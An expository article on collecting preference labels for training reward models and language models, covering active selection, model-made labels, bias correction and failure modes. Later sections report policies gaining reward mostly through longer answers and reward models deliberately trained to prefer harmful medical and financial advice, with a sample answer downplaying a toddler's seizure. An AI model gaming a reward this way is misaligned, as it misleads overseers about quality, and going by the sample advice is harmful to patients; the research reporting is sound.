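Researchers disagree about which pairs are the most informative. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend asking about near-ties. They assume that the true score is a weighted sum of known features, and aim to identify the better answer in every pair of a fixed collection. Many earlier methods ask about the pair whose score difference is least certain. For example, a reward model might put one answer ahead by 4 points, give or take 3, in one pair, and by 0.2, give or take 0.5, in another. Those methods would ask about the first pair, even though we already know which of its answers is better. Zhao and Jun's simpler method asks about the pair for which the margin of error minus the estimated lead is largest. That quantity is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so the method asks about the second, where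 either answer could still be better.

They also prove a limit on the number of labels for a more elaborate method. Its main term is proportional to

$$\rho^* = \min_{\lambda}\max_{z}\frac{z^\top H(\lambda)^{-1}z}{(z^\top\theta)^2}.$$

Here $z$ lists the differences between two answers on each feature, and $\theta$ contains the true weights, so $z^\top\theta$ is the true lead. The plan $\lambda$ gives the share of labels spent on each pair, and $H(\lambda)$ measures how much information those labels give about the weights. The fraction divides the squared error in a predicted lead by the squared lead, so halving all the leads roughly quadruples the main term. If no lead exceeds 3 points, this term is at most 2.8 times the matching term in a lower bound for any method, ignoring logarithmic factors.

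In an example from the paper, 100 pairs each depend on a different feature, and 99 have a lead of 1 point while one has a lead of 0.1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, a rule that always asks about the least certain difference needs about $100/0.1^2 = 10{,}000$ labels, because it asks about all 100 pairs equally often. Zhao and Jun's simpler rule needs about $100 + 1/0.1^2 = 200$.

However, the guarantee isn't useful for deciding how many labels to collect. With four features, 100 pairs and 95% confidence, the warm-up stage of the guaranteed method alone would need more than 470,000 labels. People taught the simulated car with about 70 labels. The method must also collect a second label for every comparison it selects in its main stage, because the proof doesn't hold if earlier answers influenced which pairs are in the final data.

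Near-ties may not deserve so much attention either. By the rule for telling two systems apart, confirming a lead of 0.1 points would take about 4,200 direct judgments, but a policy that learned to choose the better answer would gain only that 0.1 points. Zhao and Jun's target counts every pair equally, and they leave open how accuracy on pairs translates into a better assistant.

Other results, such as Pukdee's with best-of-16 pairs, favour larger gaps. But a comparison with a very large gap teaches little, because the preferred response is already obvious. *Avoiding exp(R) Scaling in RLHF Through Preference-Based Exploration* (2025) points out that the number of labels required by existing online methods, active or not, grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. This matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where preferences are very one-sided. The paper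 introduces a method whose label requirement grows only polynomially.

### When random pairs do as well

Even with simulated raters, active selection doesn't always help. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared it with random selection, collecting labels online in both cases. Models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained with DPO on harmlessness, helpfulness and following instructions, using labels from reward models and GPT-5 models. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's answers were most uncertain, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement in win rate, and each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. When GPT-5-mini rated harmlessness, random selection consistently gave the higher win rate.

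Oh and colleagues suggest that a pretrained policy's own answers are already informative, so a random sample contains most of what selection would find. If so, the main benefit comes from online collection. But they tested only one selection rule, and they used neither an ensemble to estimate uncertainty nor the separate reward model that Asghari's method relied on. The two experiments therefore don't contradict each other, and together they suggest that a good estimate of uncertainty matters more than the decision to select.

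Active selection made some fragile runs more stable. When Oh and colleagues trained the small Gemma-2B model for harmlessness with one of the reward models, random selection lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 9.6 points on average, because some runs collapsed. With active selection, accuracy hardly changed. The difference between the two methods was much smaller for stronger base models. With the weakest reward model as rater, some policies reached win rates above 90% while losing more than 10 points on the benchmarks, a loss that win rates alone would not show.

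### Why selection can fail with real people

In September 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reported a direct test with human labels. The researchers compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk or a hand twirl a pen. In the main experiment, each learner started with eight synthetic labels and then requested 60 more. Up to about 15% of the labels were wrong. Choosing pairs by expected information significantly improved three of the five methods. An ordinary ensemble of five networks improved the most, while the paper's own method did about as well with random pairs as with chosen ones. Choosing pairs by variance or by average uncertainty did not improve either of the two best methods.

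With labels from crowdworkers, none of the five active versions beat random selection. None of the methods predicted the crowd's choices well with either active or random selection. Differences in the crowdworkers' preferences are a likely reason, but the test was not repeated with one person's labels, so labeling mistakes can't be ruled out as another cause.

Rater errors make selection less valuable because the selected pairs are often hard to judge. In the wine-stain example, suppose raters mislabel A and D 30% of the time, because they have to weigh a useful warning against its length, but mislabel C and D only 5% of the time, because one answer is off topic. The expected information then falls from 0.32 bits to 0.045 for A and D, and from 0.10 to 0.059 for C and D. C and D is now the more informative pair, but a program that ignores rater error would still choose A and D.

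Differences in taste cause another problem. Some raters might consider the remark about water in food positive and others neutral. If they split evenly, their labels contradict each other, and the reward models may keep making different predictions for similar pairs. The program then collects more labels on a question that has no single answer. Even if the models eventually converge on 50%, the project has used those labels to learn that people disagree rather than what they prefer.

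The simulated raters in these experiments are inconsistent at a realistic rate. Dwaracherla's gave the same label twice only 62% of the time on average, close to the 63% agreement between crowdworkers and researchers on the Anthropic data used to train the simulator. But the simulator's errors are random draws around one fixed set of scores, and they follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. More of these errors would not reproduce people's shared shortcuts or lasting differences in taste.

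Gemma and Gemini also come from the same company, so the reward model may find Gemini's choices easier to learn than people's. Asghari and colleagues expect their results to hold for people because their simulated rater was much larger than the policy and made more complex choices. The crowdworker result is a reason to doubt this, but it comes from small networks and robot tasks. Repeating the Gemma experiment with people making the 20,000 choices would be a much better test.

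### Helping people answer the selected questions

A project can make hard questions easier by telling raters what to look for. Merker and colleagues, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested this in October 2026 with 12 people and a simulated robot arm carrying a mug of coffee. The robot started with a flawed estimate of the reward, learned from demonstrations that neglected one feature, such as the distance to a laptop. In some conditions, the researchers reset the estimate for that feature so that the robot's questions would focus on it. In some, they also told participants which feature was uncertain.

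After ten questions per task, both changes had significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together than separately. Participants found the questions easier with explanations and reported a lower workload, but they did not clearly prefer having the explanations. Some disliked having to focus on one feature when they wanted to balance several. In simulation, when only one feature was unclear, the reward learned with explanations improved over the first few questions and then got worse, because answers about that feature alone don't show how to weigh it against the others.

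All four conditions used active selection, so the study doesn't show that it beats random questions with real people. The researchers also told participants which four goals to follow and gave the robot the correct list of neglected features, so the results couldn't be affected by differences in taste or by the robot misidentifying those features. In simulation, where the robot had to work out the neglected features itself, resetting its beliefs raised the reward by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard active selection.

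A project can also choose who answers each question. Liu and colleagues describe methods that send each question to the rater whose expertise should be most useful, or that choose the question and the rater together. This could help when raters differ in skill, but when they differ in taste, choosing raters also means choosing whose preferences the system will learn.

### What live collection costs

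Online collection requires people to provide labels during training. With batches of 64, Asghari's method would need 313 rounds to collect 20,000 labels, and each round can start only after the previous one has finished.

Suppose a comparison takes two minutes, and updating the models and writing new answers takes ten minutes per round. With 64 raters, collection takes about 63 hours, but the raters spend most of that time waiting, and the project pays for about 4,000 hours. Collecting 200,000 labels offline would take about 6,700 hours of work, so needing only a tenth as many labels cuts paid time by just 40%. With eight raters, paid time drops to about 1,100 hours, but the work takes 17 eight-hour days. Larger batches or other work during the gaps would reduce the waiting, though larger batches also make the labels lag further behind the policy.

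Besides the waiting, raters have to work steadily, which Christiano's contractors did not. The labelling software and the training run also have to work at the same time, so a fault in either can stop both. Active selection adds computing, since the policy has to generate many answers that nobody will read. The extra time varies widely. In the *Subspace Inference* experiments, selection raised the fastest method's running time from 9.9 to 12.1 minutes, while Oh and colleagues saw a twentyfold increase.

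Quality control is also harder when labels are collected during training. A team that collects large batches in advance, as Stiennon's did, can check the labels, retrain careless raters and discard bad work before training starts. In live collection, the policy may have learned from a mistake before anyone notices it. If raters favor copied sentences early on, later answers will contain more copying, and raters will see fewer good alternatives. Correcting the labels afterwards doesn't supply the comparisons that the project would have collected from a better policy.

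Collecting comparisons in rounds, as Meta did weekly for Llama 2, avoids much of this by keeping the data fairly fresh while leaving some time for checks. A team that uses active selection also needs a separate set of randomly chosen pairs for testing. Selected pairs are unusually hard, so low accuracy or low agreement on them doesn't show how the reward model or the raters do on ordinary pairs. If the team also labels some random pairs during training, it can check whether selection saves any labels with its own raters.

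## Letting models supply most of the labels

Active selection reduces the number of judgments a project needs. A project can also keep a large training set and have a model supply most of the labels. A language model can label a pair for a cent or two, but buying more of its labels doesn't average out mistakes it makes consistently.

Projects divide labeling between people and models in several ways. A language model can judge every pair from written instructions, without any human labels. A small model can learn from a few hundred or a few thousand human comparisons and then label the rest. People can check only the pairs that a model labels with low confidence. Or they can label a random sample, which a statistical correction then uses to remove the model's bias from the remaining labels.

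### What the same money buys

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and synthetic data by price instead of by number of examples. An 8-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model wrote both sides of the synthetic conversations, ending each with two alternative replies. Another model, Qwen-3-32B, compared the two replies 32 times in random order, and the majority choice became the label. Each labeled pair cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries. The team priced a human pair at $1.30, based on what crowdworkers had cost in an earlier project.

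| Budget | Human pairs | Synthetic helpfulness pairs | Synthetic summary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | About 9,800 | About 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | About 39,000 | About 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | About 98,000 | About 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on each data set, first to imitate the chosen answers and then with DPO. On helpfulness, most of the improvement from synthetic data came from the first few hundred dollars spent. The same amount bought at most a few hundred human pairs from HelpSteer3, which barely improved the models. With $13,000 of human data, two of the three models did better than with any amount of synthetic data.

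Banerjee and colleagues say human data needed a budget roughly two orders of magnitude larger, but $13,000 is 32 to 65 times the $200 to $400 at which synthetic data did well. They tested no helpfulness budget between $1,000 and $13,000, so human data may have caught up with synthetic data anywhere between about 770 and 10,000 pairs. The assumed price per pair is probably too low for HelpSteer3, because each of its pairs had at least three human judgments.

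On summarization, models trained on human data never matched those trained on synthetic data. With human data, Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 59% against reference summaries, compared with 72% with synthetic data. Qwen-2.5-7B's win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% with 230 pairs of human data, and took about 6,000 pairs to recover.

Price can't explain the result on summaries. Most of the synthetic gain came within the first $100, or about 5,200 pairs, so synthetic data apparently beat human data with fewer pairs as well as less money. The two sources also had different prompts and answers. The synthetic answers came from a capable assistant, and the models learned to imitate them before DPO began, so much of the gain may have come from good examples rather than good labels. The experiment shows which complete data set to buy, but not whether a model's label is as useful as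 a person's on the same pair.

The source of human data mattered too. Training on Reddit votes made all three models worse, even after the team restricted the data to well-structured question-and-answer forums.

### A few hundred labels for 50,000 pairs

When no model can judge answers by the preferences a project wants, a small classifier can learn those preferences from people's judgments. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, from August 2026, trained such a classifier, called a linear probe, on 500 comparisons. Each layer of a language model produces a list of numbers as the model reads an answer. The probe computes a weighted sum of the numbers from three layers near the middle, using weights trained to separate chosen answers from rejected ones. It then scores both answers in each unlabelled pair and marks the higher-scoring one as better.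 Training the probe takes less than a minute on one graphics processor.

On Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, the probes matched the human labels 58% to 62% of the time. Asking the language model directly would have been simpler, but five models with up to 14 billion parameters matched the labels only 47% to 51% of the time, which is about chance.

The researchers compared two policies to find out how many human labels the probe could replace. One was trained with DPO on up to 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe, and the other was trained directly on increasing numbers of human labels. The table shows how often a model judge preferred the probe-trained policy, minus how often it preferred the one trained on human labels.

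| Model | 500 human labels | 1,000 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +18 points | +6 | −21 | −21 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | −6 | −26 | −39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +11 | +6 | −18 | −36 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | +3 | +6 | −13 | −32 |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | −3 | +2 | −32 | −47 |

Human labels began to outperform the probe at between 1,000 and 2,500 labels for four of the five models, and at fewer than 1,000 for Gemma. With 500 test prompts, a six-point lead could be due to chance, so the two methods were roughly level at 1,000 labels.

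If the probe's errors were random, we would expect about the same crossover. A probe that matches 58% of human labels reverses the other 42%, so each of its labels is worth $(1-2\times0.42)^2$, or about 2.6%, of a human label. At 62%, each is worth about 5.8%. By this estimate, 50,000 probe labels are worth between 1,300 and 2,900 human labels. The errors aren't random, so the close match may be partly luck. But it suggests that labels barely better than chance can be useful in large numbers, and that a project able to collect a few thousand human labels should train on those directly.

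The paper also reports that policies trained on probe labels sometimes beat policies trained on 50,000 human labels. These wins came mostly with IPO, a variant of DPO, and are hard to attribute to the probe. On Nectar, another preference data set, Llama 3.2 1B trained with IPO on probe labels usually beat the version trained on the original labels, but usually lost to one trained on random labels.

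### Giving confident labels more weight

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained a small reward model on human comparisons and used it to label the remaining pairs for a larger policy. They multiplied each pair's training loss by the small model's confidence,

$$C = 2\,(p - 0.5),$$

where $p$ is the probability it gave to the answer it chose. A pair with $p = 0.95$ counts nine times as much as one with $p = 0.55$. In one low-confidence pair from Anthropic's data, both replies read "You're welcome." Ordinary training would give the arbitrary human label on that pair full weight.

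With human labels on 20% of Anthropic's pairs, the weighted method scored 70.3%, compared with 69.7% for DPO trained on all the human labels. That difference is too small to mean much, since each figure comes from one run. The 20% was about 14,000 comparisons, far more than the probe's 500. With half as many, the small model's labels were clearly less accurate.

In a related test, training on a model's labels for only the 30% of pairs where it was most confident worked better than training on human labels for every pair. The test changed both the labeller and the choice of pairs, so human labels on the same pairs might have done just as well.

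### How people and models divided the work at Skywork

*Skywork-Reward-V2* used both people and language models to label public preference data. People first labelled a varied set of pairs, following a written protocol. A reward model was then trained on labels from language models and tested on the human labels. For each pair the reward model got wrong, a program retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs, and it retrieved fewer for pairs the model got right. A group of language models labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples. Each human label could therefore be used repeatedly, both to test the reward model and to guide the language models' labelling.

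After eight rounds, this stage had produced about a million pairs, some labelled by people and some by models. The final training set had 26 million pairs, so people labelled less than about 4% of them, and possibly much less.

The human labels contributed far out of proportion to their number. In a test of the first round, adding pairs filtered by people raised the average benchmark score by 2.3 points, compared with 0.1 for pairs filtered by language models alone. Showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs improved their filtering by 0.9 points.

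The information and tools people had also made a large difference. When they saw only the conversation and two answers, their labels added 0.4 points. Giving them notes on what a good answer to each request should contain raised the gain to 1.1 points, and letting them also use search engines, run code and consult language models raised it to 3.2. People were not allowed to leave the decision to a model, but labels made with this much help are not purely human.

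The second stage involved no people. A pair kept its existing label if the reward model's prediction matched it. Otherwise, the language models determined the label. A project could send these doubtful pairs to people instead, but it would still miss errors that a model makes with high confidence. For example, a model that always favours longer answers may be most confident when the longer answer is worse. Discarding the probe's least confident labels also made the rest only slightly more accurate, so its confidence was a poor guide to its mistakes. People therefore also need to check some randomly chosen pairs.

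### Correcting the model's bias

Simply mixing human and synthetic data worked badly for Banerjee and colleagues. They spent $13,000 on mixtures, with 95% to 99% of it going to human data. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B had a lower win rate with every mixture than with human data alone, and a much lower one than with synthetic data alone. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical correction, instead uses the human labels to measure how wrong the model's labels are.

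Suppose researchers want to estimate how often people prefer the shorter of two answers. In this invented example, a model labels 10,000 pairs and picks the shorter answer in 40% of them. On another 200 pairs, chosen at random, people pick the shorter answer in 58% and the model picks it in 38%, so the model's figure is 20 points too low. Adding 20 points to the 40% gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

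The general formula starts from the human figure:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar y_{\text{checked}} + \lambda\,\big(\bar f_{\text{rest}} - \bar f_{\text{checked}}\big).$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average of the human labels and $\bar f$ is the average of the model's, on either the 200 checked pairs or the 10,000 others. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is $58 + (40 - 38) = 60$. The term in brackets is positive because the 200 checked pairs happened to favour short answers slightly less than the others did. Over many random samples this term averages zero, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is.

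The gain in precision is limited. The 200 human labels alone give a standard error of 3.5 points. Suppose the model agrees with people except on 40 of the 200 pairs, where it wrongly picks the longer answer. The correction then reduces the standard error to 2.9 points, or to 2.6 with the best value of $\lambda$, about 0.66. At 2.6 points, the estimate is as precise as one from about 350 human labels alone. Even unlimited model labels would raise that equivalent to only about 360, because the model's error still has to be measured on 200 pairs.

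Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, get past this limit by accepting some bias. They apply the correction to gradients, which tell a training program how to change a model's weights, and combine three of them at each step:

$$g = (1-a-b)\,g^{\text{model}}_{\text{checked}} + a\,g^{\text{human}}_{\text{checked}} + b\,g^{\text{model}}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Setting $a = 1$ removes all the bias, as in the example. Setting $a = 0$ and $b = 1$ trains on the model's labels alone. In between, a share $1-a$ of the bias remains. When model labels are plentiful, the best value is

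$$a = \frac{\text{bias}^2}{\text{bias}^2 + \text{error}^2},$$

where the error is the standard error left after full correction. Applied to the example, a bias of 20 points and an error of 2.6 give $a = 0.98$, so the program should correct almost completely. If the bias were only 2 points and the error stayed the same, $a$ would be 0.37. Correcting such a small bias fully would add more random error than it removed. In practice the bias is unknown, so the method adjusts $a$ and $b$ during training.

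In the hardest test of reward models, 1% of about 78,000 pairs kept their original labels and the simulated labeller got 20% of the others wrong. The method reached 77% accuracy, compared with 70% for an unbiased correction and 64% for training on the original labels alone. With DPO, the method reached 72% using original labels on 5% of the pairs. Training only on original labels reached 68%, even with labels on 30% of the pairs.

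These experiments don't show that the correction works on human preferences. The researchers collected no new human labels, and the original labels in the DPO test came from GPT-4. In most tests, they made the model's labels by reversing original ones at random, so there was little systematic bias to remove. They also tried four real reward models as labellers. One had random weights, and its labels matched the original ones 50% of the time, so they contained no information about preferences. The method still scored 71% with these labels, compared with 66% without any model labels. Some of the improvement in the other tests may therefore also have come from a side effect, such as less overfitting, rather than from information in the added labels.

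### Who judged the results

If one model labels the training data and a similar model judges the outcome, the judge may give higher scores to outputs that fit the two models' shared biases, even if they are no better. Most of the evidence for using model-generated labels is open to this objection.

| Study | Who judged the result | Human check |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues | gpt-oss-20b | Two of the authors, 50 comparisons per task |
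| *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* | Qwen 2.5 14B | Four annotators, 250 comparisons in all |
| Afzali and colleagues | Reward models and GPT-4 | None |
| Frankel and colleagues | Existing labels and benchmarks | No new human judgments |

Banerjee and colleagues used models from different companies to label and to judge, which avoids the most direct form of favouritism. On helpfulness, their judge agreed with the two human annotators 72% and 76% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. On summaries, the judge agreed with the annotators 78% and 66% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 60% of the time. With 50 comparisons, each figure could be off by 12 points or more. Similar agreement rates also can't rule out favouritism, because when the judge disagreed with people, it might mostly have favoured the models trained on synthetic data. A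 better test would be to have people directly compare models trained on the two sources.

The judge's instructions may have affected the result on summaries. The judge was instructed to reject any summary that was longer than the post or contained repeated passages, before considering accuracy or coverage. Outputs from models trained on human summary data averaged 213 tokens, compared with 92 for models trained on synthetic data. The models trained on human data may therefore have lost some comparisons because they failed to stop writing.

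The helpfulness result is harder to explain by bias in the judge. If the judge favoured models trained on synthetic data, human data would have caught up sooner under a neutral judge, so $13,000 may overstate the cost. But the bias would have to be very large to hide a benefit from the first few hundred human pairs.

The human check supports the main finding about the probe. People compared about 40 pairs of outputs for each of six matchups. With DPO, they preferred the policy trained on 50,000 human labels over the probe-trained one by about three to one. But the evidence for the crossover between 1,000 and 2,500 labels comes only from the model judge. That is a weakness on Anthropic's data, where a Qwen model of the same size predicted human choices no better than chance.

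The results of Afzali and colleagues warrant more caution. For Anthropic's data, their main judge was a reward model from the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, which was itself trained mostly on labels that models had made or checked. GPT-4 gave broadly similar results, but it may favor the same kinds of answers. Their finding that small models' labels beat human ones therefore means that other models rated the resulting answers higher, though people might not.

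### Preferences the labelling model does not know

A labelling model can agree well with people in general and still be nearly useless for a particular group. Suppose a group disagrees with the majority on 40% of pairs, and a model matches the majority 80% of the time everywhere. The model then matches the group on $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$ of pairs. If its errors were random, 50,000 of its labels would still be as informative as about 720 labels from the group. But the errors are concentrated on the pairs where the group differs from the majority, and the model is wrong on 80% of those, so a policy trained on its labels would learn the majority's preferences.

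Training language models as assistants may make this worse. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation* examined PRISM, which records each rater's age and where they live. In a language model that had only been pretrained, the answers a group chose and those it rejected had clearly different average representations. In the version trained as an assistant, this difference shrank or disappeared, although assistant training usually increased it on standard preference data. A project serving an unusual group may therefore do better to train its probe on the pretrained model.

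The human labels also have to cover everything the policy should learn, because any imbalance in them carries over to every pair the small model labels. Afzali and colleagues varied the mix of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons used to train their small labeller. Moving from an even split to 80% harmlessness lowered the policy's helpfulness score by 3.1 points, and moving to 80% helpfulness lowered its harmlessness score by 4.4.

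Even a well-matched labeller can become outdated as the policy changes. When the same researchers used their small model to label a policy's new answers during training, the policy scored 55% on Anthropic's data. It scored 85% when a ready-made reward model of similar size labelled the answers instead. The small model had learned only from older answers, which looked quite different from the new ones.

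The most direct test with an unusual group used 500 labels from PRISM raters in Africa aged 18 to 24 to train a probe, which then labelled about 27,000 pairs. A model judge would have brought in other people's preferences, and the researchers had no access to the original raters, so they measured how similar the policies' answers were to the ones the group had chosen. In six of eight comparisons, the probe-trained policy's answers were closer to those choices than the answers of a policy trained directly on all of the group's own labels, though often by very little. Similar wording doesn't establish that the group would prefer the answers, which only its members could confirm.

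## Why small labelling projects fail

A project with a few hundred to a few thousand human comparisons can fail even if its raters are careful. The reward model may learn nothing, or it may learn a rule that fits the labels but doesn't match what the raters cared about. The team can also train a policy for too long against a reward model that was adequate at first. Teams can miss these failures because overall accuracy or the policy's score may still look normal, but testing for each one takes fairly little effort.

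| Failure | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model stays near chance | Measure accuracy on new pairs, separately for each task | Close to 50% on new pairs |
| It learns a shortcut | Test pairs on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer | Accuracy drops sharply on those pairs |
| It fails outside the labelled prompts | Hold out a whole type of prompt, and label some of the policy's own outputs | Accuracy drops on either |
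| The policy trains too far | Have people compare saved copies of the policy with the starting policy | The win rate falls while the score rises |
| The result depends on the run | Repeat the training with other random seeds | Runs differ as much as the methods do |

### Reward models that stay near chance

Gao's reward models learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Newer base models seem to start learning from fewer, but some tasks remain hard. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained one reward model on three simulated robot tasks, with 2,000 simulated comparisons for each. On new pairs, it was right 78% of the time on average, but only 58% of the time for picking up a puck and carrying it past a wall, compared with 87% for pushing the puck and 89% for pushing it past a wall.

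Accuracy on the training pairs helps explain such a result. If it is also near 50%, the model may need more training, or the labels may contain no pattern it can find. If it is high, the model has memorised the pairs. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports memorisation in a model trained on scientists' judgments of research hypotheses. When the researchers added pairs whose labels followed from other pairs (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), accuracy reached about 90% on the training pairs but stayed below 60% on new ones.

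### Shortcuts that fit the labels

Small data sets contain many accidental patterns. Suppose a reward model can detect 1,000 independent features that have nothing to do with quality, such as which answer has more commas. In 100 comparisons, a typical feature will match the raters' choices about half the time, but the best-matching feature will match about 66% of them by chance. In 10,000 comparisons, the best-matching feature will match only about 52%.

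More labels remove accidental patterns, but not patterns caused by how a team collects its data. Hwang and colleagues deliberately created such a pattern. Their simulated robot had to pick up the larger of two cubes, and the larger cube was red in every training pair for that task. After 1,000 simulated comparisons, an ordinary reward model was right on 98% of similar pairs but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. With camera images and 500 comparisons, the figures were 83% and 17%, so the model usually ranked the wrong cube higher.

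The researchers then varied the number of comparisons for a reward model that learned two tasks, picking up the larger cube and placing it in a bin. They also tested a method that received a reason with each comparison ("the cube is larger") and tied the reward to features related to that reason.

| Comparisons per task | Accuracy with colours swapped, ordinary training | With reasons |
|---|---|---|
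| 200 | 57% | 73% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% |

In the picking task, 200 comparisons with reasons gave better results than 2,000 without them. When only a quarter of 1,000 comparisons included reasons, accuracy on this task was still 78%. However, a program supplied the reasons, and they were always correct, which people's explanations might not be.

The most familiar shortcut in text is length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied 19,600 human comparisons of long answers to questions. Always choosing the longer answer matched 55.7% of the labels, and a trained reward model matched 61.5%. The researchers then removed pairs until longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, and the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%. Having fewer pairs may have caused some of that fall.

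Models trained on forum votes learned to favour longer answers long before they learned the exceptions. Small labelling projects have less data than the forum set, so their models may well be more vulnerable to this bias.

A policy can achieve a good win rate largely by writing longer answers. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy on the learned reward, 98% of the rise in reward came from longer answers. Simulated judges still preferred the policy to its starting point 58% of the time. A policy rewarded only for approaching a target length won 56% of the time.

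Reporting accuracy separately for pairs in which raters chose the longer answer and pairs in which they chose the shorter one shows whether a reward model has just learned to prefer longer answers. In the test data of *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), raters chose the longer answer in 58% of pairs, so a model that always picks the longer answer would score a plausible 58% overall, but 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) use a check that also works for other shortcuts. They change an answer's surface features without changing its meaning, then see whether the reward model's preference flips. This check needs no new human labels.

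*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting one bias can lead a policy to exploit another. It cites earlier work in which two corrections for length more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters wanted the longer answer. A gentler option is to add automatically generated pairs that rank even the rejected answer to a prompt above the preferred answer to a different prompt. When Singhal and colleagues did this, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.72 to 0.35, and accuracy rose slightly, to 62.5%.

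### Outside the labelled data

Many reward models can fit the same labels equally well. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compared 25 reward models that had similar accuracy on familiar data and found that they diverged on other data. Two models that had started from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best. Testing on more pairs from the original source could not show which model to trust.

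A public benchmark has a similar limitation. Razin and colleagues point out that a reward model scores only the policy's own outputs on the training prompts, and these outputs and prompts may be quite different from the benchmark's. A small project therefore learns more from labelling some of its trained policy's answers than from a benchmark score.

Errors on unfamiliar answers can lead to overoptimisation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) illustrates the risk with three possible answers, the worst of which also has the least certain score. In 39% of 1,000 simulations, a policy trained on the noisy scores ended up worse than it started. This almost never happened when training relied less on uncertain scores.

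*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes a more complete failure in a simple simulated environment. The researchers trained new policies from scratch on a finished reward model. Some did much better than the policy trained alongside the reward model, but almost as many did much worse, with true rewards near zero. The reward model gave high scores to situations outside its training data. Combining several reward models prevented the failures, so a small project may want to train several even if it doesn't use them to select comparisons.

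### Differences between training runs

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan also trained ten reward models with the same data and settings. The models gave widely different scores to one correct answer about who created Superman. Small data sets allow few training steps for such differences to even out, since 1,000 pairs in batches of 16 make only 63 steps.

Few reward-learning projects repeat their training often enough to measure how much scores vary between runs, so the clearest figures come from other kinds of training. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times on the same written examples of reasoning in Greek. They changed only the random seed, which sets some of the starting weights and the order of the data, and the model scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. This 7.7-point range was larger than the effect of any change they had made to the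 data or method.

They calculated how many runs of each method would be needed to detect a difference of $\Delta$ points with 90% probability, given the standard deviation of 4.4 points between runs:

$$n \approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\times 4.4}{\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The largest reported effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per method to detect, and an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, which may also differ for reward learning.

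Other studies found similar variation. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a model's harmfulness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 depending on the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train policies on two reward objectives, three times each. For one objective, the measured effects were 0.046, −0.070 and 0.110, so a single run could have shown either a positive or a negative effect.

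Collecting more human comparisons of two finished policies doesn't solve this problem. A thousand comparisons may show convincingly that one policy is better, but not that its training method or its extra labels made it better.

### How 1,000 narrow pairs changed reward models

A small set of comparisons can also change a reward model too much. In language models, *emergent misalignment* is when harmful training in one narrow area leads to harmful behaviour in others. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, looked for the same effect in two 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 reward models, which had learned from 26 million pairs.

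The researchers trained copies of each model on 1,000 more pairs, all about either medicine or finance. A language model had written a sound answer and a plausible but harmful answer to each request, and they deliberately marked the harmful one as better. In one pair, a parent asks what to do after a two-year-old's first seizure. The sound answer advises seeing a doctor that day, while the harmful one says there is usually no need to rush to an emergency department.

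They then tested the models on 799 pairs of answers that a different language model had written about eight kinds of advice. Before the extra training, both reward models had scored the sound answer higher every time.

| Reward model | Subject of the 1,000 pairs | Harmful answer preferred on the seven other subjects | Change in RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-based | Medicine | 86% | −5.3 points |
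| Llama-based | Finance | 97% | −4.8 |
| Qwen-based | Medicine | 90% | −3.5 |
| Qwen-based | Finance | 95% | −3.1 |

A team that checked only the benchmark might have accepted these models. Even after the harmful training, both Llama-based models scored higher on it than the original Qwen-based one.

The researchers also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the label favoured the politer one. The Llama-based control scored the harmful advice higher in 9.5% of the test pairs, up from zero. The sound answer's average lead shrank from 37 points to 3. It also fell from 2.8 times its standard deviation to 1.3 times, so rescaling the scores would not undo the change. The polite answers were longer and contained more hedging words, as did many of the harmful test answers, so the control may have learned to reward those features as a shortcut.

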